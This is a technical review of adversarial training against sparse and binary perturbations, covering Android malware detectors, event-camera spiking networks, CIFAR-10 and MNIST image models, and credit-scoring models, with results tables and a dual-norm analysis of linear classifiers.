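DeepTrust won the feature-flip track of a 2025 competition on robust Android malware detection, which required detectors to flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) trained its networks with a method that keeps every element of the perturbation at −1, 0 or 1, so nothing needs rounding. The method changes the features with the largest gradients and randomly undoes some changes if there are too many. To save time, it reuses each batch of apps for several updates of both the model and the perturbation.

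The first test of this method used a single small network with a training limit of 75 flips. When the attacker could change 25 features, the share of malware detected rose from 15.3% with ordinary training to 31.4%. At 100 changes, it rose from 5.2% to 10.0%. Detection of unaltered malware also rose, from 75.4% to 81.4%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network flagging more apps overall, as in the 2018 experiments.

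The full system uses two networks in sequence. The first has strong adversarial training, and the system flags an app as malicious if this network gives it a fairly high score. Otherwise, a second network with weaker adversarial training examines the app. If the second result is inconclusive, the system applies a lower threshold to the first network's score. The table shows the share of malware detected by DeepTrust and three other detectors, all with false positives below 1%. The last column covers real apps that the attacker modified and rebuilt, changing at most 100 features.

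| Detector | No attack | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips | Modified apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM (linear, with evenly spread weights) | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Drebin (linear) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| C-PCT (neural network) | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |

DeepTrust did far better than the others, but it still missed four fifths of the malware at 100 flips. Its first network alone detected slightly more at 25 flips (47.0%) but less at 100 (12.4%), and its false positive rate of 1.7% was above the limit. The full sequence of networks therefore helped mainly against larger attacks and in reducing false alarms.

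The competition's attacks were gradient-free genetic searches, which repeatedly combine and vary sets of changes and keep those that lower the detector's malware score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that switching between dissimilar networks makes the score hard for an attacker to follow. That could hinder the search without removing the detector's errors, much as gradient masking does, so a white-box attack such as σ-binary might find more of them.

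### From flipped features to real programs

A list of features describes a program, so an attacker has to produce a working program that matches the altered list. A detector that resisted every set of flips within a budget would also resist every real modification that stays within that budget. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this resistance, because it uses only the flips that its attack finds. A real modification may also change more features than the budget allows.

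DeepTrust had the most encouraging result, with its detection rate falling by less than one point when the attacker had to modify real apps, compared with 58 points when the attacker could flip 100 features directly. The attack on real apps still cut SecSVM's detection rate from 75.4% to 11.7%, but it was more restricted than flipping features. It could use only changes that let the app build without errors, and it had to rebuild the app for every candidate it tried.

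Bostani and colleagues found that the result of adversarial training depends on how well the training attack covers the features that real attackers change. They tested their detectors against PK-Greedy, which has full access to the model, and EvadeDroid, which uses only the model's outputs. A neural network trained on Drebin features with JSMA, which does not enforce the practical limits on apps, gained 59.3 points of robust accuracy against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid. Training with PK-Greedy added 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. With the compact RAMDA features, training with EvadeDroid protected the network well against both attacks.

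Training against realistic attacks is also slow. An attack that modifies actual apps takes over 200 seconds per example, while PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second. Working out in advance which features each modification changes, then applying those changes to the feature lists, cut the 200 seconds to about one. Even so, training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take 15 hours per pass through the data.

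Some attacks that preserve a program's function may still fail in practice. Bostani and colleagues point out that a defender can filter out additions like those Grosse and colleagues made before the app reaches the detector, so a test that allows such additions may underestimate how well the whole system works.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a Windows malware detector that converts each file into an image. Training the detector with l-infinity PGD on those images reduced the success of PGD attacks from 100% to 3.2% in the best version. But PGD training gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, an attack that rewrites parts of the program while preserving its function.

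Training on programs altered by MalGuise reduced the attack's success rate from 13% to 5%. This training lowered detection of unaltered malware by at most 4 points, but PGD still fooled the detector every time. The detector's input images are not binary, so the experiment doesn't test training against feature flips. The mismatch between the two attacks is also larger than it would be with flips, because PGD changes every pixel slightly while MalGuise changes only a few parts of the file.

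## What did a comparison of budgets on event-camera data find?

Recordings from event cameras can also consist of 0s and 1s. Each pixel works independently and reports an event only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. An event consists of the pixel's two coordinates, the time and a polarity. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (Lee and Myung, 2021) defines the polarity as +1 for brighter and −1 for darker. The times are precise to the microsecond, which makes these cameras useful for fast motion and robotics (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*).

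Spiking neural networks suit this data because their neurons also communicate through brief, all-or-nothing spikes. On specialised chips, a neuron that doesn't fire uses almost no energy, according to Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. Each neuron has a membrane potential $u$, which incoming spikes can raise and which leaks away over time:

$$u[t] = \tau\,u[t-1] + \text{input}[t]$$

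The neuron fires when $u$ reaches a threshold, then resets to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1, $\tau$ is 0.5 and each incoming spike adds 0.7. Two spikes in consecutive time steps bring the potential to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives one step later, the potential reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, and the neuron does not fire. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that neurons close to their threshold are the most likely to switch under a small disturbance.

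Many of these networks read the events as a grid. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides each recording into 10 time bins, with one cell for each combination of pixel, polarity and bin. An integer grid stores the number of events in each cell. A binary grid, the only format most of the chips accept, stores 1 if there were any events and 0 otherwise. A camera with 128 × 128 pixels gives a grid of 10 × 2 × 128 × 128 = 327,680 cells.

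### Flip attacks on binary grids

An attack on a binary grid can add or delete spikes but must keep every cell at 0 or 1, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*. The budget is therefore the number of cells it can flip, as it is for malware features.

Most flip attacks score the cells, select some within the budget and project the result back onto a valid binary grid. The scores usually come from gradients. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the attack replaces it with a smooth "surrogate" that is largest near the threshold.

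The attack by Lun and colleagues works as follows:

1. It computes a gradient for every cell and discards the cells where a flip would make the attack weaker.
2. It selects the 10 cells with the largest remaining gradients, then 20 in the next round, 30 in the one after, and so on.
3. It flips each selected cell on its own, measures how the loss actually changes and applies the flips that help.
4. Once the network makes an error, it undoes the least important flips, as many as it can without losing the error.

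This attack makes only complete flips, so it needs no rounding. The trial flips in step 3 make up for errors in the gradient's predictions.

Lun and colleagues tested the attack on VGGSNN, a spiking convolutional network, using DVS-Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures. With fewer than 800 flips, about 0.24% of the grid, the attack succeeded on 52% of the clips that the network had classified correctly. With no limit on flips, it succeeded every time, and the median attack needed about 770 flips.

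### Moving spikes in time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, designed an attack that moves existing spikes to other time bins without adding or deleting any. Each spike keeps its pixel and polarity, and no two spikes with the same pixel and polarity may share a bin. On an integer grid, all the events in a cell move together and count as one spike. A check on how often each pixel fires would therefore not detect the attack.

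If $\delta_k$ is the number of bins by which spike $k$ moves, the three budgets are:

- The l-infinity timing budget limits the largest shift, $\max_k |\delta_k|$.
- The l1 timing budget limits the total shift, $\sum_k |\delta_k|$.
- The l0 timing budget limits the number of spikes that move at all.

These budgets limit shifts in time, whereas the budgets in the earlier experiments limit changes to input values. Suppose a pixel on a binary grid has spikes in bins 2 and 5, and the attacker moves them to bins 3 and 9. The largest shift is 4, the total shift is 5 and the number of moved spikes is 2. The same attack flips four input values, so its l0 and l1 sizes, measured on those values, are both 4. Its l-infinity size is 1, and would be 1 however far the spikes moved.

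The attack gives every spike a probability for each bin it might move to. These probabilities define a "soft" grid, in which a spike can be spread over several bins. To get a real grid, the attack ranks all the possible moves by probability and accepts them in order, skipping any that would cause a collision, until it reaches the budget. The network's input is always the real grid, while the gradients for the next update come from the soft one. The attack penalizes soft grids that put too many spikes in one bin or exceed the budget.

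On DVS-Gesture with VGGSNN and a binary grid, moving up to 4,000 spikes fooled the network on 98.9% of the clips it had classified correctly. That was about 2.45% of the spikes. Yu and colleagues report that the flip attack of Lun and colleagues succeeded on 85.0% with 4,000 flips. But each move changes two cells, one where the spike was and one where it goes. With 2,000 moves, which change at most 4,000 cells, the retiming attack succeeded on 87.2%, so the two attacks were about equally strong. (The paper's experiment on filters gives the flip attack a success rate of 100% at 4,000 flips, which it doesn't reconcile with the 85.0%.)

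The largest-shift budget allows far more change overall than the other two. If 4,000 spikes are 2.45% of the total, an average clip has about 163,000 spikes. Moving a tenth of them by one bin each stays within a largest-shift budget of 1, but adds up to a total shift of about 16,000 bins.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because event cameras have small timing errors. But each bin covers a tenth of a clip, and natural timing errors are much smaller than that, so they could normally move an event into another bin only if it was already close to the edge of its own.

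### Adversarial training against retiming

Yu and colleagues trained VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture with each timing budget separately. The training attacks could move every spike by one bin, produce a total shift of 8,000 bins or move 4,000 spikes. The tables show accuracy on all 288 test clips. For the undefended networks, the paper gives attack success rates, which convert to robust accuracy as

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

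The first table is for binary grids:

| Training budget | Clean | Largest shift 1 | Largest shift 3 | Total shift 2,000 | Total shift 8,000 | 1,000 moved | 4,000 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Largest shift 1 | 22.9% | 9.7% | 7.3% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 19.5% | 10.4% |
| Total shift 8,000 | 48.3% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 27.8% | 6.3% |
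| 4,000 moved | 22.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% | 14.6% | 5.6% |

Adversarial training failed on binary grids, lowering clean accuracy by 47 to 73 points and raising robust accuracy under the matching attack by only 5 or 6. Even the improved robust accuracy was close to or below the 9% expected from guessing among 11 gestures. Under the smaller attacks, the undefended network was much more accurate than any of the adversarially trained ones.

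Training worked better on integer grids:

| Training budget | Clean | Largest shift 1 | Largest shift 3 | Total shift 2,000 | Total shift 8,000 | 1,000 moved | 4,000 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 80.9% | 42.7% | 74.3% | 30.9% |
| Largest shift 1 | 52.1% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 44.8% | 34.7% | 46.9% | 39.2% |
| Total shift 8,000 | 68.8% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 64.6% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
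| 4,000 moved | 72.2% | 41.0% | 37.5% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 51.4% |

The total-shift model scored 12 points higher than the undefended network under its matching attack, and the moved-spike model scored 20 points higher under its own. Each model also resisted the other's attack, and the total-shift model did slightly better than the moved-spike model even when the attack could move 4,000 spikes.

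The largest-shift model scored 27.1% under the attack it was trained on, below the undefended network's 32.3%. The other two trained models each reached about 41% under that attack.

Training also made the network less accurate under small attacks. When the attacker could move 1,000 spikes, the undefended network kept 74.3% accuracy and the moved-spike model 70.5%. That difference is only 11 clips, so it could be chance, but the difference of about 14 points at a total shift of 2,000 is less likely to be. The two better models overtook the undefended network when the attacker could move 2,000 spikes, with 64.6% accuracy each against its 56.2%. An attacker limited to smaller changes would therefore do more damage to the trained models, which also make more errors when there is no attack.

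The true robust accuracy of the trained models is probably lower than the figures in the table. The total-shift model was more accurate when spikes could move by three bins than when they could move by one. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed some errors.

Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to how destructive the retiming attack is. They think the loss is smaller on integer grids because a binary grid records only whether a cell is occupied, so a one-bin shift can switch a pattern on or off. Event counts usually change more gradually from one bin to the next, and the network's normalisation also reduces the effect of a shift. They give a mathematical argument for this but no experiment that separates the causes.

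The search used in training may also partly explain the poor robustness, though not the large loss of clean accuracy. To save time, it optimises the soft grid and produces a real grid only at the end. When the test attack used the soft grid in the same way, its success rate against the undefended integer-grid network fell from 85.0% to 63.0% at a maximum shift of 3. The models may therefore have trained on weaker examples than the ones they faced in testing.

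The number of time bins also affects the attack's success rate. On the undefended binary-grid network, a total-shift attack of 8,000 succeeded on 98.5% of correctly classified clips with 10 bins and 29.1% with 40. Yu and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and several architectures, but tested adversarial training only on DVS-Gesture, with VGGSNN and 10 bins.

### Comparison with standard adversarial training

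The paper also reports integer-grid models trained with attacks that change the values in the grid. The l-infinity models used PGD, and the l1 models used l1-APGD. The l0 models used binary flips, in an attack based on the one by Balkanski and colleagues. Each method appears at two budgets, in units that the paper doesn't explain. The averages below cover nine retiming attacks, three for each timing budget:

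| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| l-infinity PGD, budget 0.4 | 71.9% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| l-infinity PGD, budget 0.5 | 64.2% | 30.7% | 44.5% |
| l1-APGD, budget 10,000 | 69.1% | 36.7% | 43.7% |
| l1-APGD, budget 14,000 | 67.0% | 35.5% | 43.2% |
| l0 flips, budget 0.32 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 48.7% |
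| l0 flips, budget 0.45 | 74.3% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| Retiming, largest shift 1 | 52.1% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Retiming, total shift 8,000 | 68.8% | 20.1% | 54.9% |
| Retiming, 4,000 moved | 72.2% | 25.9% | 53.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that retiming training lowers attack success rates by about 9 to 15 points at similar clean accuracy. But success rates don't count the errors that training introduces on unaltered clips. The best retiming model has 6 points higher robust accuracy than the best flip-trained model, but 9 points lower clean accuracy.

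Most of the standard methods gave little or no benefit on average. Under retiming, the l1 models were less accurate than the undefended network, and the l-infinity models were about equal to it. The flip-trained models did slightly better, and their advantage grew with the size of the attack. When 4,000 spikes could move, the flip-trained model with a budget of 0.45 kept 48.3% accuracy, compared with 30.9% for the undefended network and 51.4% for the model trained on that exact attack. Moving a spike empties one cell and fills another, much like a pair of flips, which may be why flip training helped.

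### Joint training and TRADES

Yu and colleagues also trained on all three timing budgets together, either averaging the losses from the three attacks or using only the attack with the highest loss. On integer grids, averaging gave 37.5% clean accuracy and 29.5% average robust accuracy, while using only the highest-loss attack gave 16.0% and 11.5%. Both versions were far below the total-shift model on both measures. Yu and colleagues suggest that the strongest attack dominates the training and makes it too aggressive.

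Joint training didn't help on binary grids either. Averaging over the attacks gave a mean robust accuracy of 12.7%, the same as the undefended network, and training on the worst attack gave 9.6%.

TRADES was tested only on binary grids, where it did better than plain adversarial training. With the largest-shift attack and a penalty weight of 0.1, its clean accuracy was 53.5%. Its robust accuracy was 13.9% at a largest shift of 1, 15.3% at a total shift of 4,000 and 19.1% with 2,000 moved spikes. Among the models from plain adversarial training, the one trained with the total-shift attack had the highest clean accuracy, 48.3%, and its robust accuracies under the same three attacks were 9.4%, 9.4% and 17.0%. Raising the TRADES penalty weight to 6 cut clean accuracy to between 12% and 22%, depending on the training attack.

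A simple filter gave higher robust accuracy than any of these binary-grid models under the attacks used in both experiments. It averages each cell with the same cell in the bins before and after it. With this filter applied to every input, clean accuracy was 56.3%, and robust accuracy was 21.5% at a largest shift of 1, 34.8% at a total shift of 8,000 and 17.7% with 4,000 moved spikes. Yu and colleagues consider such filters inadequate because they reduce clean accuracy, but plain adversarial training reduced it more. They don't say whether the attack took the filter into account, and an attack that did might succeed more often.

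### A smaller loss on another dataset

Lee and Myung had earlier trained an ordinary convolutional network against shifts in event times and lost much less clean accuracy. They used N-Caltech101, which contains event-camera recordings of pictures of objects. Adversarial training raised accuracy under time shifts from 2.99% to 52.79% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.99% to 80.67%.

Their grid stores event times as cell values, so a small shift changes a value slightly instead of emptying one cell and filling another. The attack is l-infinity PGD on those times, with a limit that shrinks as the bins get shorter. Changing the times this way is closer to adversarial training on images than to moving whole spikes between bins, which probably explains part of the difference in lost clean accuracy. The networks and datasets also differ, so the two results can't show how much of the loss comes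 from the attack itself.

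## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the others?

Training against one kind of attack often gives some protection against another, but much less than training against the other kind directly. The amount depends on which two kinds are involved. Testing with a weak attack can make the protection look several times larger than it is.

### An early result on handwritten digits

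One early source of the view that adversarial training protects only against attacks in the norm used for training is a test of an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked this network within l2 and l0 budgets as well. They ran several attacks for each norm and kept the smallest successful change to each digit.

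| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity attack, 0.3 | l2 attack, 1.5 | l0 attack, 12 pixels | Median pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% | 9 |
| Trained against l-infinity | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% | 4 |
| Rounds each pixel to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% | 11 |

Schott and colleagues concluded that the defence overfits to the l-infinity norm. The l0 results support this, since l-infinity training made the network easier to fool by changing a few pixels. Even random salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, fooled the trained network with a median of 13.5 changed pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended one.

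The l2 results are less clear-cut. The trained network kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for the undefended one, so training gave some protection. Testing with only gradient attacks would have made the gain look much larger. DeepFool, which follows gradients to the nearest decision boundary, left the trained network with 91% accuracy under the l2 budget. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers, left it with 37%.

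MNIST is also an unusual test, because nearly every pixel is black or white. Rounding each pixel to black or white erases any change that doesn't cross the midpoint, which explains how the third network in the table resisted most l-infinity attacks without adversarial training. This method doesn't work for photographs, so results on CIFAR-10 are a better guide.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table combines results from strong tests of CIFAR-10 models. The l-infinity figures are AutoAttack results from RobustBench. The l1 figures come from Croce and Hein, who used l1-AutoAttack, except the figure for undefended networks, which comes from Shirian and colleagues, who used l1-APGD. The l0 figures come from Zhong and Liu, who used Sparse-AutoAttack.

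| Trained to resist | l-infinity attack, 8/255 | l1 attack, 12 | l0 attack, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | about 4% at a budget of only 4 | 0.0% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 58.5–67.3% | 4.9–15.1% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, 0.5 | no figure | 24.0–31.0% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1, 12 | no figure | 60.3% | 16.8–16.9% |
| l0, 20 pixels | no figure | no figure | 36.2–61.7% |

The models differ between columns, so a row doesn't describe a single network. In the l0 column, the l-infinity and l2 ranges each cover a ResNet-18, a PreActResNet-18 and two WideResNet-28s, while the l1- and l0-trained models are all PreActResNet-18s. In the l1 column, the l1-trained model is a ResNet-18, and the l-infinity and l2 ranges cover several architectures at the usual budgets. The l-infinity range in that column leaves out a model that kept 16.9% but had heavy gradient masking.

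Two of the l-infinity-trained models in the l0 column also have RobustBench figures. The PreActResNet-18 kept 58.5% accuracy under l-infinity attack and 5.3% when the attacker could change 20 pixels. The figures for one of the WideResNets were 67.3% and 5.9%.

l-infinity training did give a small amount of protection against l1 attacks. The trained models kept 4.9–15.1% accuracy at a budget of 12, while an undefended network had already fallen to about 4% at a third of that budget. l2 training protected much better, and its weakest model was more robust than any of the l-infinity-trained ones. The differences were similar at an l1 budget of 8, where the l-infinity-trained models kept 16.0–30.1%, the l2-trained models 42.9–50.7% and the l1-trained model 70.6%.

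In these results, adversarial training gave some protection outside its own norm. At an l1 budget of 12, the l2-trained models, which were trained without l1 attacks, had between 40% and 51% of the l1-trained model's robust accuracy.

Training against l-infinity attacks, however, gives almost no protection against changes to 20 pixels. Under this attack, l-infinity-trained models were correct on less than 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would be correct on 10%, whatever the attacker did. The l-infinity-trained models did better than an undefended network, but not by enough to be useful as a defence.

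Among the models trained for other norms, the two l1-trained ones resisted l0 attacks best, even though they were small networks. Of the l2-trained models, the two small networks kept 4.9% and 7.2% accuracy under l0 attacks, while the two WideResNets kept 10.2% and 14.1%. Larger size may have helped there, but the l-infinity-trained models showed no such difference, and there were too few models, trained in different ways, to be sure.

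Adversarial training needs a strong attack as well as the right norm. The two models that Zhong and Liu trained with PGD0, a weak l0 attack, did worse against 20-pixel l0 attacks than any of the ten models trained for other norms.

The choice of test attack matters just as much. At the same 20-pixel limit, the l-infinity-trained models kept 49–55% accuracy against SparseFool but only 21–29% against PGD0. Testing with SparseFool alone would have suggested that l-infinity training protects well against sparse attacks.

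### How weak are l-infinity-trained models against l1 attacks?

A more recent comparison also found that l-infinity-trained models are vulnerable to l1 attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten such models from RobustBench against several kinds of attack, including l1, l2 and l-infinity. Accuracy under the most damaging kind averaged 23.5 points lower than under l-infinity attack. In all four models with a detailed breakdown, l1 attacks were the most damaging.

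The size of that gap is less reliable than its direction. The only l1 attack was EAD, with budgets from 1 to 10, and EAD can miss many errors. Croce and Hein tested one l-infinity-trained model at a budget of 12 and measured 26.2% accuracy under EAD but 8.3% under l1-AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably have widened Talluri's gap. The comparison also included no l0 attacks, which might have lowered accuracy even more.

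### The reverse direction

This report has no good accuracy figures for l1- or l0-trained models under l-infinity attack, or for l0-trained models under l1 attack, because the evaluations behind the CIFAR-10 table don't cover those cases.

The best available evidence is Scionis and colleagues' ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models. An l1-trained model ranked near the top under l0, l1 and l2 attacks but near the bottom under l-infinity attacks. The model that ranked first under l-infinity attacks was in the bottom half under the other three, and the two l0-trained models showed the opposite pattern.

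This suggests that sparse training gives relatively little protection against small changes to every value. But many of the models in the comparison had l-infinity training, so an l1-trained model could rank below them and still be far more robust than an undefended network.

The rankings also show that a model's robustness to each attack depends on more than its training norm. Of two ResNet-18s from the same earlier work, one ranked fifth under l0 and in the top two under l1 and l2, while the other ranked 19th under l0 and ninth under l-infinity. On ImageNet, three models ranked near the top under all four norms.

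Training on the same budget as the attack also does not always give the best protection. In Yu and colleagues' event-camera experiments on integer grids, two models trained on other timing budgets were more robust to one-bin shifts than the model trained on those shifts.

Researchers could get better measurements for images without training every model from scratch. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* reports that a robust model can gain robustness in a different norm after three more passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, or one through ImageNet. Researchers could fine-tune the same network separately for l1, l2 and l-infinity, then test each version under every norm, to remove the differences in architecture that complicate the table above.

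### Scattered pixels, rows and patches

Protection can be incomplete even when two attacks both change only a few pixels. Zhong and Liu tested their l0-trained models, which had learned from changes to scattered pixels, against attacks on whole rows and square patches. They also trained separate models on each of these shapes. The table gives robust accuracy under the version of Sparse-AutoAttack for the shape in question:

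| Dataset and attack | Most pixels changed | Undefended | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

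Training on scattered pixels helped in every case, but how much it helped depended on the shape of the attack. Against rows on ImageNet-100, the model trained on scattered pixels came within 11 points of the model trained on rows. Against patches on the same dataset, it was 25 or 26 points behind.

The CIFAR-10 model was weak against 5×5 patches even though it had trained against changes to as many as 120 pixels anywhere in the image, a budget that allows every possible 5×5 patch. If training had covered the whole budget, the model should have resisted patches about as well as the patch-trained model did. It probably didn't because the training attack seldom chose 25 neighbouring pixels. Training with a large budget therefore protects against attacks within a smaller budget it contains only if the training attack finds the strong perturbations in both.

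The patch results also show that the l0 figures for these models are too high. Two 3×3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so any two-patch attack is also valid under the 20-pixel budget. The true robust accuracy of the model trained on scattered pixels therefore can't be higher than 46.7% at 20 pixels, although the unrestricted search gave 61.7%.

The error is much larger on ImageNet-100. The model kept 61.2% accuracy under the ordinary 200-pixel attack, but two 10×10 patches, which also change at most 200 pixels, reduced it to 10.0%. The ordinary attack can change any 200 pixels, so it has far more combinations to search, and on most of these images it evidently failed to find a damaging patch within its budget.

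These lower figures narrow the gap between l0 training and the other kinds, but don't close it on CIFAR-10, where no l1-, l2- or l-infinity-trained model kept more than 17% accuracy against 20-pixel attacks. Patch attacks might lower those models' accuracy too.

### Training on one attack and testing on another in credit scoring

Protection can also fail to carry over when the inputs are not images. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether borrowers would repay, using data on nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The attacks could alter only details that an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan.

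The study compared four attacks:

- FGSM and PGD both had an l-infinity budget of 0.1, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1.
- DeepFool looked for the smallest change that would move an applicant across the decision boundary.
- Salt-and-pepper noise moved some numerical values to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories, with the amount of corruption set to 0.1.

The noise resembles an l0 attack because it makes large changes to a few values. But those values are selected at random, so the noise is a much weaker test than an attack that searches for the worst ones.

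For each attack, the team trained models on 80% clean and 20% altered data. The table shows results for a neural network, measured by area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is how well a model ranks loans by risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every repaid loan ranks above every default.

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
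| Clean only | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| With FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| With PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| With DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| With salt-and-pepper noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| With a mixture | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training against FGSM protected almost perfectly against PGD, and vice versa. This is weak evidence of protection across threat models, because the two attacks use the same budget and both follow the sign of the gradient. In a logistic regression model, where the gradient always points the same way, the two attacks had identical effects on the scores.

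Training on the gradient attacks gave no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Under the noise, the AUC was 0.855 with clean training and 0.854 with PGD training. Training on the noise didn't help against PGD either, and lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.872 to 0.862. The study's transformer and logistic regression models also showed no protection in either direction.

The high scores for FGSM and PGD training overstate the robustness gained. The PGD-trained network ranked loans better under PGD attack than on clean data (AUC 0.959 versus 0.895). Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift the features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognize. The attacks were meant to make likely defaulters look like reliable borrowers, and the share of repaid loans classified correctly was the same with and without them. The attacks therefore seem to have altered only the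 defaulters' applications, so a model could identify defaulters by detecting the alteration.

DeepFool makes the smallest change it can, so its perturbations are harder to recognize in this way. Training on them raised the AUC under PGD from 0.872 to 0.889, a smaller gain, but probably a better measure of real robustness. It didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. When the team repeated the experiment with loans from another platform, Prosper, training on one gradient attack again protected against others, and protection against the noise was again weak.

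## Why does protection carry over in some cases and not in others?

Networks trained against l-infinity attacks have a little resistance to l1 attacks and almost no resistance to l0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. Training against l2 attacks protects more broadly. Much of this pattern already appears in linear classifiers, where a short calculation gives the exact effect of each attack.

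### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts its sign. The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. If the valid input range is ignored, the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers the margin to

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) - \epsilon \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

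The norm $\|w\|_q$ is called the dual of the norm that limits the attack:

- An l-infinity attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ against its weight, so the margin falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.
- An l1 attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so the margin falls by $\epsilon \max_i |w_i|$.
- An l2 attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so the margin falls by $\epsilon \|w\|_2$.

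Adversarial training replaces the margin in the loss with this reduced margin. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Training against l1 attacks penalises only the largest of these values, which makes the weights more equal in size.

The worst l0 attack is easy to find, even though the l0 count isn't a norm and so has no dual. If feature $i$ can move by at most $r_i$ in the harmful direction, changing it lowers the margin by up to $|w_i| r_i$. The attacker picks the $k$ features with the largest products. If features have no valid range, $r_i$ has no limit, and changing one feature with a nonzero weight can reverse any prediction.

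Suppose all features lie between −1 and 1. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, which has the value 1. Classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features, which all have the value 0.1.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without an attack | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Margin after every feature moves by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
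| Margin after one feature moves by 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Features an l0 attacker must change to reverse the prediction | 1 | 10 |

A resists small changes to every feature, and B resists large changes to a few. Both are at an l2 distance of 1 from the decision boundary, so training against l2 attacks doesn't favor either. This helps explain why l2 training gives some protection against both kinds of change.

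*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested the calculation on spam and malicious PDF files. It trained linear support vector machines with different penalties on the weights, then measured their performance as an attacker changed more words or keywords. The classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly, as expected from the dual norm. SecSVM, the Android detector with evenly spread weights, also resisted feature flips better than the ordinary linear detector. By contrast, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links sparse weights in linear classifiers to l-infinity robustness, and finds no such link for l2.

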